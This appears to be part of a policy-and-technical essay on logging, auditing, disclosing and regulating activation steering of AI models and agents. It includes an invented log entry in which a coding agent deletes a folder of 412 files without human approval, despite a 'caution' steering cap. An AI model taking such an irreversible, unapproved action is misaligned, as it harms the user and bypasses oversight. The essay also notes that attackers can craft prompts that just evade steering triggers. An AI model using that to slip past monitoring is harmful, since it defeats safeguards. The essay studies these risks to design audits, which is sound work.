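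Logging every activation in full would give investigators the most information, but it would threaten users' privacy. Mishra and colleagues recovered prompts exactly from unsteered activations, so a company that stores whole activations is in effect storing its users' text. Logging only the activations' projections onto a few directions would reveal far less and take up little space. The company can keep the full text in a separate store with stricter access controls.

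The invented entry below is for a coding agent that a user has asked to free up disk space. A fingerprint is a short code computed from a file, and any change to the file changes the code.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Time and place in task | 3 December 2026, 14:07:22 UTC; task 8841, step 63 |
| Model weights | Fingerprint 7c1e |
| Steered configuration | Version 12, fingerprint a94f |
| Direction and layers | "Caution", version 3; layers 40 to 47 |
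| Strength | Floor of 1.50 on the projection |
| Trigger | Rule 17: deleting files AND NOT confirmed by user; true from token 96 |
| Lowest reading at layer 40 before the change | 0.50, at token 131 |
| Reading at that token after the change | 1.50 |
| Tokens edited | 41 of 212 |
| Source of the edit | Automatic; not requested by agent or user |
| Configuration approved by | Safety team and security team, 18 November 2026 |
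| Tool call and result | Delete folder exports/2024; 412 files deleted |
| Human approval of the call | Not requested |
| Saved for replay | Full context, sampling settings, random seed, state of the files |

An investigator could tell from this entry that the agent's reading was 1.00 below the floor, that the software raised it as designed, and that the agent deleted the folder anyway. The entry also shows that no person approved the deletion. The investigator could then compare the fingerprints with the company's test records to check whether anyone had tested this exact configuration.

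The entry can't show whether the agent would have deleted the folder without steering. The cap may have caused the deletion, since Anthropic found that steering towards "peaceful" made an agent more destructive. To find out, the investigator would have to replay the step from the saved context, say 100 times with the cap and 100 times without. If the agent deleted the folder 62 times with the cap and 8 times without, the cap probably contributed. A result of 62 against 55 would be weak evidence, because chance alone can produce gaps of up to about 14.

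The entry also doesn't establish that the "caution" direction represents caution. The investigator would need the rest of the task's log to learn whether the user wanted the folder deleted, or whether steering at an earlier step led the agent to this course of action.

The company could also alter the entry later. A standard protection is to link the entries:

code for entry n = H(entry n, code for entry n − 1)

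where H is the function that computes fingerprints. If the company sends the latest code to an outside party every hour, any later change to an old entry produces a mismatch. This costs almost nothing, but it can't reveal an entry that was false from the start or an edit that the company never logged.

### What the user sees

A company can tell users nothing, publish a general notice, notify them of each edit, or give them their own steering log. With a cap, notices of each edit would soon become useless. If the cap's floor lies near the average for ordinary replies, as it seems to in Lu and colleagues' experiments, about half of all replies would carry a notice.

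It makes sense to match the notice to the consequences of the steering. A general notice is enough for changes of tone or format, but a deliberately weakened answer calls for an immediate one, like Fable 5's visible fallback. When steering occurs just before an irreversible action, such as a deletion, noting it in the agent's record of that action would let the user check the result. Software that calls the agent needs the same information in machine-readable form. The main drawback for the company is that attackers can use immediate notices to find out what triggers the steering.

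### When to test again

Xiong and colleagues advise testing again whenever the steering vector, layers or strength change, much as developers retest software after a patch. They suggest comparing the model with and without steering and testing more than refusals, since steering could plausibly also affect truthfulness, privacy or whether a model puts formatting instructions above safety policy.

Their list of changes is too short for agents, because a new trigger, base model, set of tools or output format can also change what steering does. For example, Chen, Siu and colleagues' vector for reducing tool use lost most of its effect when the agent used a different output format from the one the vector came from. If the fingerprint of the steered configuration covers all of these, changing any of them produces a new fingerprint, which shows that the old test results no longer apply.

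Full tests after every change would be expensive, so companies will want a quick version for small changes. That version still needs enough harmful requests to detect a real rise in attack success. A rise from 2 to 5 per cent is well within chance variation with 100 requests per condition, but just large enough to stand out with 400, the size of the set Xiong and colleagues used. The developer pays for these tests, and users benefit from safeguards that still work after an update.

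### Probes kept out of steering

A company that steers an agent along a probe's direction cannot use that probe to show that steering worked, because an edit at the layer the probe reads changes its score directly. If the probe's weights and the steering direction are the same unit vector and the steering strength is 2, the raw score rises by exactly 2, even if the agent's behaviour stays the same. The higher score confirms that the software applied the edit, but not that the agent has become safer.

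A reserved probe is one that the company never steers with, never shows to the agent and never uses to choose settings. The last condition is the easiest to break by accident. Suppose engineers try 20 steering settings that do nothing, and each has a 5 per cent chance of looking good on the probe. There is a 64 per cent chance that at least one will look good, and if they pick that one, its result on the probe is not evidence that it works.

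A reserved probe at right angles to the steering direction isn't necessarily independent of it, because later layers mix the coordinates. Independence also depends on the probe's training data. If two probes each miss 10 per cent of harmful cases, both will miss the same case only 1 per cent of the time when their errors are independent, but they may miss the same 10 per cent if they learned from the same examples.

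An auditor can run the agent's saved text through an unsteered copy of the model and read the reserved probe there, so that steering affects the reading only through the text it helped to produce. Ideally the auditor would also train the probe and keep its weights secret from the company.

If a probe is reserved for the auditor, the company can't use what may be one of its best detectors to prevent harm. The auditor could replace the reserved probe every few months and give the company the old one for everyday monitoring. Auditors and anyone who relies on their findings benefit most from this arrangement.

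### What current rules require

In the European Union, the developer of a frontier model probably has to document steering that it uses as a safeguard. It is less clear whether it has to document steering used for ordinary product reasons. US state laws leave much of the decision about whether to document steering to the developer.

*Article 53* of the EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation up to date and give it to regulators on request. For models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones, *Annex XI* requires the documentation to cover "model adaptations, including alignment and fine-tuning" and explain how the software components fit together. The annex doesn't mention steering, but a steering vector is a model adaptation in the ordinary sense and the software that applies it is a component, so a provider would struggle to justify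 leaving them out.

The details are in the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), which companies can voluntarily follow to comply with the Act. It requires signatories to describe "all safety mitigations implemented", with their limitations, in a report to the EU's AI Office. They can't redact this report except where national security law requires it. A cap meant to reduce a systemic risk clearly belongs in the report.

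A steering vector for JSON output isn't a safety mitigation, but if it weakens refusals, it may materially change the model's tendencies and undermine the company's case that the risks are acceptable. If it does, the company must update its report, and must finish the update before it ships a deliberate change. This duty works only if the company tests for such side effects, because otherwise it won't know that it has anything to report.

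The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, an online copy of the same part of the code, has other gaps. Companies must include the system prompt in their report, but there is no matching requirement for steering directions. They must give outside evaluators access to the most capable version on the market and to the version with the fewest safety mitigations, but the steered version that most users get may be neither. However, reports on serious incidents must analyse the root cause, including any failure of a mitigation, which would be hard for a steered agent without a steering log.

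These duties mostly don't reach a company that steers someone else's open model. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that modifies a model takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. Processing a million tokens to build a steering vector takes less than a ten-millionth of the compute needed to train the same model on 15 trillion tokens, but compute is a poor measure of how much steering can change a model.

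The Act does require automatic logs for "high-risk" systems, such as some used in hiring or medicine. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 12*, this requirement starts in December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system. The logs must help identify risks and unplanned changes that affect compliance, which could include steering events. However, an ordinary coding agent would probably not count as high-risk.

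California's SB 53 applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, according to the National Law Review. They must publish a transparency report before deploying a new frontier model or "a substantially modified version" of an existing one. Under Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, large developers describe in their own published frameworks how they decide which modifications are substantial. A company could therefore leave changes to steering out of its definition. If it included them, it would break the law by making materially false statements about following its framework, unless those statements were reasonable and made in good faith.

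The text of New York's RAISE Act published by the New York State Senate has the same trigger for transparency reports. The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois has a similar law that starts in 2027, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026).

The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) argues that mandatory transparency suits a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. That is a fair reason not to put specific rules about steering vectors in a statute. Regulators could still ask developers to state whether their definition of a substantial modification covers changes made while the model runs.

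### Openness without helping attackers

Full disclosure can make a safeguard easier to evade. Anyone who has an open model's weights, the steering direction and the trigger's threshold can search for prompts that just avoid setting off the trigger. The danger is smaller for a closed model, because an attacker who sees only text can't compute the projection of the model's internal state onto that direction, but can still learn from a published rule what to avoid. Rozenfeld and colleagues acknowledge this risk for GAVEL. They argue that a scammer who avoids threats also weakens the scam, a claim that is plausible but untested.

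The table compares three ways to be open about steering while limiting what attackers learn.

| | Public notice | Confidential disclosure to auditors | Proof of what the company ran |
|---|---|---|---|
| What outsiders learn | Purpose of the steering and how often it acts | Auditors see directions, thresholds and logs; the public sees their conclusions | That the company used the configuration it registered |
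| Whom or what they must trust | The company | The auditors, and the company's copy of the system | The hardware or the mathematics |
| Help to attackers | Some, if the notice is detailed | Little, unless the information leaks | Very little |
| Main cost | More probing and complaints | Auditors' time and secure access | Special hardware or a lot of extra computation |

Existing rules combine the first two. The European code gives regulators the full report and the public a summary that omits details that would undermine a safeguard. California lets developers redact their published documents, but they must describe and justify each redaction as far as security allows, and keep the original for five years. California's rule is a good model for steering because readers at least know that something is missing.

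In a confidential audit, a company could show auditors one configuration and use another. Proof of what the company ran would address this weakness. As a first step, the company can publish a fingerprint of its steered configuration combined with a long random number, which stops outsiders from guessing thresholds and checking each guess against the fingerprint. The company can later reveal the configuration and the number to an auditor, who can confirm that they match the fingerprint. This prevents the company from substituting a different configuration for the one it registered, but doesn't show that it ran the registered one.

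Some processors can sign a statement of which software they have loaded, so a user's computer could check that the registered configuration is in use before sending a request. The user then has to trust the chip's maker and the security of its keys. A zero-knowledge proof avoids the need for that trust by showing that an output came from the registered weights and vectors, without revealing either. But producing such a proof takes far more computation than running the model, so it is impractical for every step of a large agent.

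A cheaper method is for auditors to replay a random sample of logged requests with the registered configuration and compare the results. Because rounding differs slightly between machines, they would have to allow for small differences in token probabilities, which could hide a very weak edit. If a company secretly steered 0.03 per cent of its traffic, the share that Anthropic expected Fable 5's hidden safeguard to affect, auditors would need about 10,000 replays for a 95 per cent chance of catching at least one case. If the steering affected 3 per cent of one organisation's requests, 99 replays from that organisation would be enough. Auditors would therefore find targeted steering much faster if customers who suspected it could submit their own requests for replay.
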